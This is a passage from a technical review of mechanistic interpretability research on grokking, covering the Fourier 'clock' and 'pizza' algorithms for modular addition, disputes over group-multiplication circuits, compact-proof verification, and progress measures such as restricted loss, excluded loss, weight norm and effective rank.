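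Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of the table used for training. They concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the algorithm, but the formula fitted some networks less well than others. One network, trained on 80% of the table, had a test accuracy above 99.95%, but it used only two frequencies and the formula explained just 64% of the variance in its logits. Some networks were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons, instead of weight decay. Their embeddings were not sparse at all, and the formula explained 71–74% of the variance for those with the lightest dropout. Evidently, a network can solve the task almost perfectly even when the formula misses much of what it computes.

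### What the first analysis left unexplained

The largest gap in Nanda and colleagues' explanation was the MLP. They described its inputs and outputs, and checked this description by running the network on every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected that this treats the MLP as a black box. They wanted an account of how the neurons produce the output, one that could be checked from the weights alone.

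They studied a variant of the network that adds modulo 59 and whose attention always weights a and b equally. Such attention can only average the waves of the two numbers, and the average points in the direction of half their sum. The MLP therefore has to double the angle. In the trained network, each neuron responded to one frequency with its own offset, or phase, φ, and it affected the output with a phase of almost exactly 2φ. The phases were spread roughly evenly round the circle. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with a row of thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area (writing k for the frequency in angular units) is

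∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the wave the network needs, apart from a factor that depends on a − b. In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles missed the true area by 3–5%. From the weights alone, they could guarantee only that the error was below 48–70%, depending on the frequency. This guarantee is loose, but describing the MLP by its outputs gives none. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Within those 100, the rectangles came within 10% of the area for 82% of the key frequencies. Because the attention was fixed in their networks, the result does not directly explain the MLP in the original network, where two attention heads do some of the multiplying.

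He et al. studied how imperfect neurons together produce a clean answer. In their network, each neuron contributes the right wave plus unwanted terms that depend on its phase. When the phases are evenly spread, most of the unwanted terms cancel out, much as errors cancel in a large vote. They proved that, with an activation of x² and every frequency equally represented, the logits have one peak at the right answer and two false peaks half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 50 + 80 modulo 113, the false peaks would be at 100 and 47. The network still answers correctly once its weights are large enough to make the difference in height decisive.

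### Why waves, and why these waves

Nanda and Lieberum also asked why training settles on particular frequencies, and why it settles on five or six of them. He et al. partly answered this for their simpler network. Each neuron starts as a random mixture of all the frequencies, which compete during training. The winner is usually a frequency that starts out strong, with its input and output phases already nearly aligned. This explains why a neuron ends up with a single frequency and why that frequency changes with the random seed, but it doesn't explain the number of frequencies in the transformer. He et al.'s 512-neuron network ended up using all 11 available frequencies, whereas the transformer kept 5 out of 56.

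They also assume that waves are the right way to describe the weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, tried to derive the waves from the training data. For a fixed a, the table matches each b with the answer b + a, so the answers are the list of inputs shifted round by a. Fourier waves are the patterns that keep their shape under every such shift, changing only where they start. Wang and colleagues calculated the gradient for a two-layer network with very small weights and found that, to a good approximation, it acts on each frequency separately. Waves are therefore a natural unit of learning for this table, regardless of how researchers choose to describe the weights.

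Wang and colleagues first assume that the network trains on the complete table, then estimate the error from using only part of it. Their derivation applies to the start of training, while the weights are small, and to networks without attention. It therefore explains why training should favour waves early on, but does not prove that the transformer had to end up with them. They applied the same method to XOR and observed the frequency it predicted, which suggests that it is not limited to addition.

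Nanda and Lieberum also did not work out how the original network memorised its training data. They trained it for 50,000 epochs but analysed it at epoch 40,000, because a second, very small change that they did not understand occurred at about epoch 43,000.

### Why this task was unusually easy

Few networks are as easy to analyse as this one. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run them all and compute exact Fourier transforms. It also has a precise mathematical solution, which Fourier analysis, a standard tool, happens to reveal. The network needs only one kind of circuit, and some of its parts hardly matter. Nanda and colleagues could remove the direct path around the MLP without changing the accuracy, which left a single main route from the neurons to the answer.

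The network was also far larger than the task required. Nanda and Lieberum point out that many of its neurons did much the same thing, whereas a language model can always use spare capacity to learn something else, so it has to use its weights more efficiently. This redundancy probably made the clusters easier to find.

In a later review of his post with Lieberum, Nanda wrote that he was proud of the work but that people often overrated it. He thought its main value was to prove that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, and he found the algorithm itself and the insights into grokking much less interesting. He thought the techniques were too closely tied to modular addition to be much use on real models, and that people underestimated how much harder even a one-layer language model would be to reverse-engineer. He also called grokking a "fragile and transitionary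 state" that appears only when the training settings are just right, and warned against treating it as a key to how language models learn.

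## Checking that the recovered algorithm is the right one

Two networks can use the same kind of waves but combine them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. Both solved the task and arranged the numbers around circles in their embeddings, but one used the Fourier algorithm, which the paper calls the clock, while the other used a previously undescribed algorithm, which it calls the pizza.

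### Two ways to add on a circle

The networks differed only in their attention. The clock network had ordinary attention. In the pizza network, Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to weight a and b equally, as in Yip and colleagues' networks, so it could only average the two embeddings.

If A and B are the angles of a and b at one frequency, the average of their two points on the circle is

cos((A−B)/2) × (cos((A+B)/2), sin((A+B)/2)).

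This point lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction is half the sum of the angles. Pairs with the same sum modulo 59 share a line, and the lines for different sums cut the disc into slices. The MLP can double this half-sum with absolute values, which pairs of neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One recipe uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, although the trained network used a more complicated combination. If C is the angle of a possible answer c, the logits at that frequency are

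clock: cos(A+B−C)

pizza: |cos((A−B)/2)| cos(A+B−C).

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm depends on a − b and makes the algorithm unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the average can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor still drops to about 0.03 for the worst pairs. Using several frequencies helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network's embedding, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while the clock network reached 100%.

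### Measurements that separate them

Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements to classify networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The two responses match in the pizza algorithm because it depends on the sum of the embeddings, whereas the clock algorithm multiplies them, so its response to one number depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is low for the pizza algorithm, whose logits depend strongly on a − b.

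| | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

They also isolated one circle and compared the formulas directly. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits, and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock could have concluded from the 75% that the network roughly followed the clock formula. Nanda and colleagues reported 64–74% for some of their less tidy networks, and it is impossible to tell from those figures alone whether the networks ran an imperfect clock or something else.

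Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions to find out which architectures favour each algorithm. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks near the boundary between the two outcomes seemed to combine both algorithms.

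Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer networks that answered every validation question correctly, only 34% passed a strict test for circular embeddings. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks used for later work.

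### The dispute over group multiplication

Two teams reached conflicting conclusions about networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task of combining two rearrangements of five objects. Power and colleagues had also used this task. There are 120 rearrangements, and the result of combining two depends on their order. They form a mathematical group, as do the numbers under addition modulo 113.

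Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained the network with representation theory in *A Toy Model of Universality*. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because that matrix is then the identity.

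Their evidence was much like Nanda and colleagues'. In their main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One assigns each rearrangement +1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other assigns it a 4 × 4 matrix. Removing the 4 × 4 product from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.79 from guessing evenly among the 120 answers.

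In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found no evidence of matrix multiplication except where the matrices were just the numbers +1 and −1. They found that the signals entering each neuron took only a few values, and that each value corresponded to a coset. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the object in one given place to another given place.

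A neuron can detect whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from place 5 to place 1. This happens only if the first rearrangement moves the object from place 5 to the same place from which the second moves an object to place 1. For places 1 to 5, the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from one rearrangement and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the other, so its total input is zero exactly when the places match. A positive total makes the neuron fire and rules out the move. ReLU discards negative totals, so other neurons with reversed signs have to detect those mismatches. Together, the results for all 25 combinations of starting and final place identify the combined rearrangement.

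Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by intervening on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input cut accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as they expected if the inputs have to cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron detect both positive and negative totals, lowered the average loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. They argued that the representation account did not predict this improvement. They also showed that a network that counts the cosets shared by ab and c would produce logits that correlate with the trace. Much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence therefore fitted either account.

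### Explanations as short proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more demanding test. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, without understanding how it works. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that accuracy is at least some high value, because it identifies cases that need no separate check. The proof cannot assume that the explanation is true, so it must assume the worst case wherever the network departs from it. An explanation that misses much of the computation therefore tends to give a guarantee near 0%.

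The method was tried on 151 transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP. The head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied what it attended to. The table shows the trade-off between length and guaranteed accuracy for three proofs.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
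|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how attention and copying work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Among short proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks whose attention followed the simple description more closely. But a guarantee can also be poor because of the proof method, even when the explanation is good. Without one algebraic trick for adding up terms, the 70.2% in the table fell to 34.9%, although the explanation was the same. Small unexplained errors can also weaken the guarantee, because a proof that assumes the worst about each of several matrices can greatly overstate their combined error.

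Yip and colleagues' black-box objection applies to the pizza analysis too, because Zhong and colleagues also described the MLP by running it on every input, which compresses nothing.

### Reconciling representations and cosets

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the proof test to 100 networks trained on the five-object task. They first found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The 4 × 4 representation has a set of five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix only shuffles them, in the same way that its rearrangement shuffles the five objects. Each neuron uses one of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons.

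Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they fit both the representation description and the coset description. Both teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained precisely how the neurons work together. The new account also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size. The rarer one needs a set of ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

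For the proof, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that followed their explanation exactly. They calculated how far its logit for the right answer exceeded the others, and how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the first margin is larger than the second, the real network must answer correctly. They proved at least 95% accuracy this way for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. They could guarantee nothing for roughly half of the networks, and many of these turned out to depart from the explanation, for instance by lacking some of the vector pairs.

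The coset account alone gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation, because their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. A failed proof is therefore only a reason to re-examine the explanation. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have exposed a wrong explanation, but passing them was only weak evidence that the explanation was right. A tight proof would be strong evidence.

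### One template, or several algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms and networks without attention all follow one template. The template resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must leave remainder 10 when divided by 91.

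In a network that adds modulo 66, a neuron at frequency 11 responds identically to numbers that differ by 6, so it detects the remainder after division by 6. A prime modulus has no such exact classes, and a neuron responds instead to numbers that lie close together on the dial at its frequency. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each neuron narrows down the possible answers, and neurons at a few frequencies together single one out. When they relabelled the numbers to put every neuron at frequency 1, first-layer neurons from all three kinds of network looked alike. But in deeper transformers, the formula needed extra terms to describe neurons after the first layer.

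The template may also help explain why Nanda and colleagues' network used so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to score the right answer well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies that seven randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring every wrong answer at least a quarter below the right one. They also found that one-layer networks without trainable embeddings use nearly all the available frequencies, and that adding trainable embeddings or another layer sharply reduces the number, though they don't know why.

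Wu and colleagues' analysis does not support the view that Stander and colleagues' result refutes the representation account, since all 100 of Wu's networks fitted both descriptions. The template covers both clock and pizza because it leaves out how a network computes its waves. The two still differ in that step, which determines whether nearly opposite numbers receive weak logits.

Descriptions at different levels of detail can both be true. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that conflict at the same level of detail. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR and listed the possible circuits. Many parts of the network reproduced XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons within one part could be interpreted as several sets of logic gates.

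Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for each. They changed an intermediate value in the algorithm to what it would be for another input, made the matching change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, each at several locations in the network. XOR has only four possible inputs, so any test has few chances to tell candidates apart, and we can't use the result to estimate how many competing explanations a circuit in a larger network would have. Still, a perfect score on these standard tests does not guarantee that an explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if each lets them predict or control the network.

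### Consequences for an account of training

That tolerance is riskier when researchers use the explanation to decide what to measure during training. On the five-object task, Chughtai and colleagues calculated restricted loss from the representations and found that it began to fall before the network generalised. Stander and colleagues measured how tightly the neurons' values clustered on cosets. In their example run, this clustering changed rapidly as the validation loss approached its low final level. In another run, one neuron already responded strongly to one coset at step 100,000, but its values settled on all the cosets only by step 130,000. The coset measure is therefore better at tracking a neuron's later refinement than at detecting its first response to a coset, and researchers who relied on it alone could conclude that the circuit formed later than it did.

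A measure of progress can be useful even if it is based on the wrong algorithm. Counting cosets and multiplying matrices tend to produce similar patterns in the logits, so Chughtai and colleagues' restricted loss can still indicate that a general solution is forming, even if the network never multiplies matrices.

Mistaking a pizza network for a clock could make its circuit appear finished before it was. Suppose researchers calculated restricted loss by keeping only the part of the logits that depends on a + b − c. This would replace the factor |cos((A−B)/2)| with its average, about 0.64, for every pair of numbers. The edited logits could then give the right answer for nearly opposite pairs that the real network still got wrong.

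## Following the circuit through training

Once researchers know which algorithm a finished network runs, they can measure how much of it had formed at earlier checkpoints. They call improvement hidden progress when such measurements detect it while loss and accuracy stay flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found hidden progress by calculating what the first steps of training should do, without reverse-engineering a network.

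### Hidden progress on sparse parity

In their task, a network receives n digits, each +1 or −1, and must output the product of k of them. It has to learn from examples which k digits matter. Pearce and colleagues used a task of this kind with 30 digits, three of which mattered.

In the parity task, a nearly correct rule is no more accurate than random guessing. If the answer is the product of digits 1, 2 and 3, a rule that multiplies digits 1, 2 and 4 is right exactly half the time. With 50 digits there are 19,600 possible triples, and accuracy doesn't show which ones are close to the right one. Training might therefore seem to be a random search for the right triple.

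Barak and colleagues found evidence that training does not work by random search. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of their million training runs did. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples also took similar amounts of time, so the starting weights mattered more than which examples were drawn.

Their theory explains what training does instead. Take a single neuron that adds up five digits, with all its weights equal to 1, and applies ReLU. Suppose the right answer y is the product of the first two digits, and the loss is −y times the neuron's output. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the gradient for the weight on digit i is

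−average of (y·xᵢ if the digits add up to more than zero, and 0 otherwise).

For digit 1, y·x₁ equals x₂, because x₁ multiplied by itself is 1. A single digit tends to agree with the majority, so the average is 0.1875. For digit 3, y·x₃ is the product x₁x₂x₃, which is only weakly related to the majority, and the average is −0.0625. The first step of gradient descent therefore raises the weights on the two relevant digits and slightly lowers the other three, even though this neuron cannot compute the parity by itself.

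The gradient for a relevant digit generally involves a product of k − 1 digits, and the gradient for an irrelevant one involves a product of k + 1. Barak and colleagues call the difference in their strength the Fourier gap. For this neuron, the gap is roughly proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2), so when there are many digits, the signal is faint and the network needs many examples to detect it. Barak and colleagues proved that networks with certain starting weights can learn parities from this signal if each training step uses a very large batch of examples. In experiments, networks succeeded even with one example per step, which the proof doesn't cover.

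They also analysed an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, each taken over a separate block of digits. They proved that when k is at least 3, the network's error stays at 49% or more for nearly all the time it needs to learn the task, and that this share of the time approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

The theory suggested a simple progress measure, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This measure grew gradually while loss and accuracy were flat, and it distinguished real training from training on noise. However, most of these networks were trained on fresh examples at every step, so they had no fixed training set to memorise. Their plateau came before they had learned anything useful, whereas in grokking it comes after the network has fitted its training data. Grokking did appear with a small fixed training set and weight decay, but the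 theory does not cover that case.

### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the Gini coefficient

Nanda and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from the finished circuit back to the training run. Their modular-addition network ended up with five key frequencies. To find out how much an earlier checkpoint relied on them, they edited its output as follows:

1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs of numbers and record the logits.
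2. Use a Fourier transform to rewrite the logits as a sum of waves in a and b.
3. For restricted loss, keep only the constant and the waves that make up the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b) at the five key frequencies. For excluded loss, remove only the key frequencies and keep everything else.
4. Turn the remaining waves back into logits and calculate the loss. For excluded loss, use only the training pairs.

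Memorised answers have no regular pattern across the addition table, so representing them as a sum of waves should take thousands of components. Restricted loss is computed from only 21 of these, too few to reproduce the memorised answers. Removing the key frequencies should hardly affect a memorising network. Excluded loss, the loss after this removal, has to be measured on the training pairs. A memorising network already does badly on new pairs, so a high loss on them wouldn't show whether the network relied on the key frequencies.

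The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a set of numbers is. Economists use it for incomes, and Nanda and colleagues used it for the strengths of the waves in the embedding and in the map from neurons to logits. If x₁ to x_m are the strengths in ascending order, the coefficient is

G = Σ(2i − m − 1)xᵢ / (m Σxᵢ).

With 56 equally strong frequencies, G is 0. With five equally strong frequencies and 51 absent ones, it is 51/56, or about 0.91.

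| Measure | Pure memorisation | Finished circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | High | Near zero |
| Excluded loss | Near zero | High |
| Gini coefficient | Low | High |

Researchers need both losses because a network can contain two complete mechanisms. If it could answer every training question either from memory or by adding angles, restricted and excluded loss would both be low. A low restricted loss shows that the key frequencies are enough to give the right answers, while a high excluded loss shows that the network can no longer answer correctly without them.

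### Three stages of training

In the main run, Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide the time before the network settled into three stages.

| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls with training loss | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

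During circuit formation, the training and test losses were both flat for 8,000 epochs. But the two circuit measures show that the key frequencies alone gave better and better answers, while the rest of the network got worse at even the training questions. The network gradually came to rely on the key frequencies instead of the rest, and its training loss hardly changed because the two together always answered the training questions correctly.

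The measures also help explain why the test loss can stay high after a useful circuit has formed. On a new pair of numbers, both the circuit and leftover memorisation contribute to the logits. Suppose the circuit puts the right answer 5 points above its rivals, but memorisation adds 8 points to a wrong one, so the network answers wrongly. If memorisation adds only 2 points, the network answers correctly, although the circuit hasn't changed. Nanda and colleagues therefore place the sudden improvement in the cleanup stage, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorising circuit.

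"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" describes the circuit as having formed "well before" grokking. That is somewhat too strong, since restricted loss kept falling during cleanup and the circuit was evidently still improving. The measures do not separate how much of the drop in test loss came from a better circuit and how much from less interference. Excluded loss is also little help in tracking the cleanup, because it had already levelled off. The evidence for the cleanup comes mainly from a sharp rise in the Gini coefficient and a sharp fall in the weight norm.

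Mallinar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, found hidden progress on modular arithmetic in a kernel method, which predicts the answer for an input from that input's similarity to the training examples. They repeatedly adjusted which features of the input counted towards similarity. The training loss was zero throughout and the test loss was flat at first, but the features gradually took on a regular, repeating structure. Hidden progress can therefore occur without a neural network or gradient descent.

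### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, followed individual neurons instead of frequencies. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples of a parity task in which only three of the 40 digits mattered, and the networks grokked.

At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed the smallest for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. The remaining neurons formed the active subnetwork. It was large before test accuracy jumped, then shrank by orders of magnitude as the network began to generalise. By the end of training, the active subnetworks in the five networks had only 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

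They then traced these few neurons back through training and compared them with the rest of the network and with a random group of the same size. All three groups had similar average weight norms until slightly before the jump, when the norm of the traced neurons began to grow rapidly. These neurons soon reproduced the full network's predictions on test data by themselves, while the combined predictions of all the other neurons got worse. Neurons that had been active during memorisation grew slightly and then died away.

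This signal came much later than the one in modular addition, where excluded loss started rising 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. This may be partly because the norm measures only the size of a neuron's weights. A neuron could gradually shift its weights towards the three relevant digits without getting any larger, and a plot of its norm would not show the change.

Merrill and colleagues speculated that their small subnetworks used variants of two designs, one with eight neurons and one with six. Three binary digits have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons can compute the parity if each detects one of them. The researchers also constructed a version that needs only six. A four-neuron solution exists too, but none of the five networks learned it. The subnetworks' neuron counts fit the proposed designs, but the researchers would have to examine the weights to confirm them.

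They also questioned whether the early, dense subnetwork only memorises. When they trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition, its test accuracy rose above chance well before it grokked. The accuracy matched what a network could achieve by swapping the two numbers and recalling the answer, for example by using a memorised 50 + 80 to answer 80 + 50. On division, where order matters, early test accuracy was close to zero. The addition network had therefore probably learned that order doesn't matter before it learned to add, so "memorisation" only approximately describes the first stage.

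### Measures built in hindsight

Restricted and excluded loss depend on the key frequencies of the finished network, which differ from seed to seed, so researchers can calculate these losses only after training. One could object that the measures were bound to show progress, since anything that dominates the finished network must have grown at some point.

The objection applies to the growth but not to its timing. If the circuit had appeared only when the test loss dropped, both measures would have stayed flat until epoch 9,400. But excluded loss rose throughout the preceding 8,000 epochs, so the network had already come to depend on those frequencies. A useful check would be to repeat the calculation with random sets of five frequencies, much as Merrill and colleagues compared their subnetwork with random groups of neurons.

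Researchers who work backwards from the finished network can also overlook mechanisms that did not survive training. Suppose a half-trained network used a sixth frequency to add numbers and later stopped using it. Restricted loss would leave out that frequency's contribution, and researchers using excluded loss would mistake it for memorisation. The sixth frequency in the main run's finished embedding, which later parts of the network hardly used, might be left over from such a mechanism.

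Some measures can be calculated without knowing the final frequencies, but most of them change late. The Gini coefficient requires only the assumption that waves are the right way to describe the network, and it rose sharply during cleanup. Researchers can calculate the size of the active subnetwork from the current checkpoint and the training data, but it shrank as the test loss fell. Of the measures on these two grokking tasks, only the weight norm gave an early signal without hindsight, because it was already falling during circuit formation. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest weight change, which needs no hindsight either, but mainly in networks trained on fresh data.

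In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that existing measures describe properties that weight decay produces in the weights, but don't prove that it had to produce them. They propose a simpler measure for modular arithmetic, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and report that it tracks the test loss almost exactly.

That makes it easy to calculate but of little use for finding hidden progress, because a quantity that moves with the test loss is flat when the test loss is flat. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Gu and colleagues count any function of the weights as a progress measure if its value shows whether grokking is occurring, while Nanda and colleagues also require it to change before grokking and to be causally linked to it. Even so, Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures do not predict when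 the jump will come, because they know of no threshold at which it has to happen.

### What counts as the same circuit

Gradient descent adjusts individual weights and does not treat any group of them as a unit, so it is unclear what it means for a circuit to be "half formed" at epoch 5,000. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, raises this problem for "circuit Darwinism", the idea that circuits are the units that training selects. The idea's predictions depend on how a circuit is defined, and the essayist came to see the definition as the main difficulty. The essay proposes looking for parts of a network that training selects together and calling those a circuit.

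To describe a sparse subnetwork as "competing" with a dense one, as Merrill and colleagues do, researchers must be able to tell the two apart throughout training. There are at least two ways to do this, and they can give different answers. Merrill and colleagues tracked the same neurons over time, while Nanda and colleagues tracked the same waves in the output, whichever neurons produced them. If one set of neurons produced the frequency 14 wave early in training and another set replaced it halfway through, restricted loss could fall smoothly while a plot of the final neurons showed them starting late.

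Restricted loss alone cannot identify which algorithm a network is running, because it depends only on the logits, and different algorithms can produce the same logits. The clock and pizza algorithms, for example, produce nearly the same ones. To show that a checkpoint already ran the final algorithm, researchers would have to repeat the analysis of attention and neurons on that checkpoint.

### When the final circuit comes after generalisation

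In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the choice reverses the order of events. They trained a graph neural network to find the shortest distance from a starting point along paths of at most two steps. This type of network stores a list of numbers for each point in a graph and updates it using the point's neighbours.

The standard method for this is the Bellman–Ford algorithm. At each step, for each point, the algorithm adds every neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting edge and keeps the smallest total. The researchers trained the network on a few graphs with up to six points and tested it on hundreds with up to 200. Training included an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight and tends to push unneeded weights to zero.

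To find the circuit, the researchers estimated how much each connection between neurons affected the output, then assembled the most important ones into complete paths from input to output. The resulting circuit had 10 of the 18,240 connections, the fewest possible according to earlier theory. On its own, it had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing it from the network raised the loss to about 21,871.

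The full network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 epochs. But the 10 connections of the final circuit, tested alone at earlier checkpoints, did not perform well until about epoch 3,000. In another set-up, the smallest circuit did not appear until around epoch 18,000. The circuit therefore seems to form long after the ability it is supposed to explain, at least when it is identified by its final connections.

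At epoch 1,000 the network had a working circuit, which He and colleagues found by searching that checkpoint afresh. It was much larger than the final circuit, and over the next 2,000 epochs the L1 penalty pruned it to 10 connections. The early circuit depended on the extra connections, so this pruning differed from the cleanup in modular addition, where weight decay removed a competing method that did not generalise.

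This network's test loss fell almost as soon as its training loss, so it did not grok. It is therefore not evidence against the order of events in the modular-addition run, but the same thing could happen there. Suppose a network first generalised with ten frequencies and later dropped five. Restricted loss, calculated from the remaining five, might fall only after the test loss had dropped, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the network had generalised without a circuit.

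Searching for a circuit at each checkpoint avoids that mistake, but the circuits found at different checkpoints may share few connections. Researchers then have to show that these circuits are versions of one mechanism, for example by checking whether each carries out the same steps of Bellman–Ford.

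## Comparing circuit measures with measures that need no circuit

Restricted and excluded loss reveal hidden progress, but researchers can compute them only if they already know the finished network's key frequencies. Several simpler measures don't require this knowledge. They describe the weights, the activations, or the shape of the loss around the current weights, and some change before test accuracy jumps. Whether they can replace circuit measures depends on how widely they apply, how much computation they need, how early they change and whether they identify what the network is learning. Lead times are only roughly comparable across papers, because some papers date the jump from 95% test accuracy and others from 98% or 99%.

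### Weight norm and effective rank

The weight norm takes almost no computation to measure, but its timing relative to the jump varies between tasks. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) set an alarm to trigger when the norm fell below 75% of its value at step 3,000. On modular multiplication, the alarm came about 450 steps after the jump, averaged over eight seeds. In a single run on the five-object rearrangement task, it came 12,600 steps before the jump. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports that norm signals separated runs that grokked from runs that did not well. But when thresholds were set to give every signal the same false-alarm rate, the total norm never triggered an alarm. Researchers test separately whether the norm causes the jump by clamping it during training.

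Effective rank measures how many directions a weight matrix really uses. Any matrix is a combination of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total strength, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

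Effective rank falls at around the time a network groks, and some researchers have proposed that a pressure towards low rank causes grokking. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested this by training one-layer transformers, similar to those of Nanda and colleagues, to add modulo 97. Networks from 29 of the 30 seeds grokked. All 29 fitted their training data within 250 steps, but the onset of grokking, the first step with 95% test accuracy, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. This spread makes it possible to see whether the timing of the fall in rank tracks memorisation or grokking.

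Mehendale and Chopra tracked the effective rank of the MLP's input weights, which is roughly the number of directions the weights use. They ignored the first 4,000 steps, when weight decay shrinks the random starting weights and so lowers the rank in every network. After that, the rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15–23% in seven that memorised without grokking. In the networks that grokked, the fall was steepest about 900 steps after the onset of grokking, whether the onset came early or late, and the two times had a correlation of 0.99. Six of the seven networks that didn't grok had weaker weight decay, which may explain part of the difference. The seventh had the standard setting, and its effective rank was about the same as that of the grokking networks before onset and far higher than theirs afterwards.

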